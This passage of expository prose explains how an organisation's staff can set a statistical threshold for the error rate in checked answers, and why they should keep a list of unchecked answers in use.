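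The staff need a threshold for ordinary errors, or they will explain each one away. Suppose the record for some kind of question shows an error rate of 1%, and the staff check 200 answers to such questions a month. They should expect to find about two errors. Chance alone would produce six or more in fewer than 2% of months, so six is a reasonable point at which to stop.

When that happens, answers from the past few months will already be in use. The organisation should therefore keep a list of every unchecked answer it uses and where, so that staff know which ones to check first.
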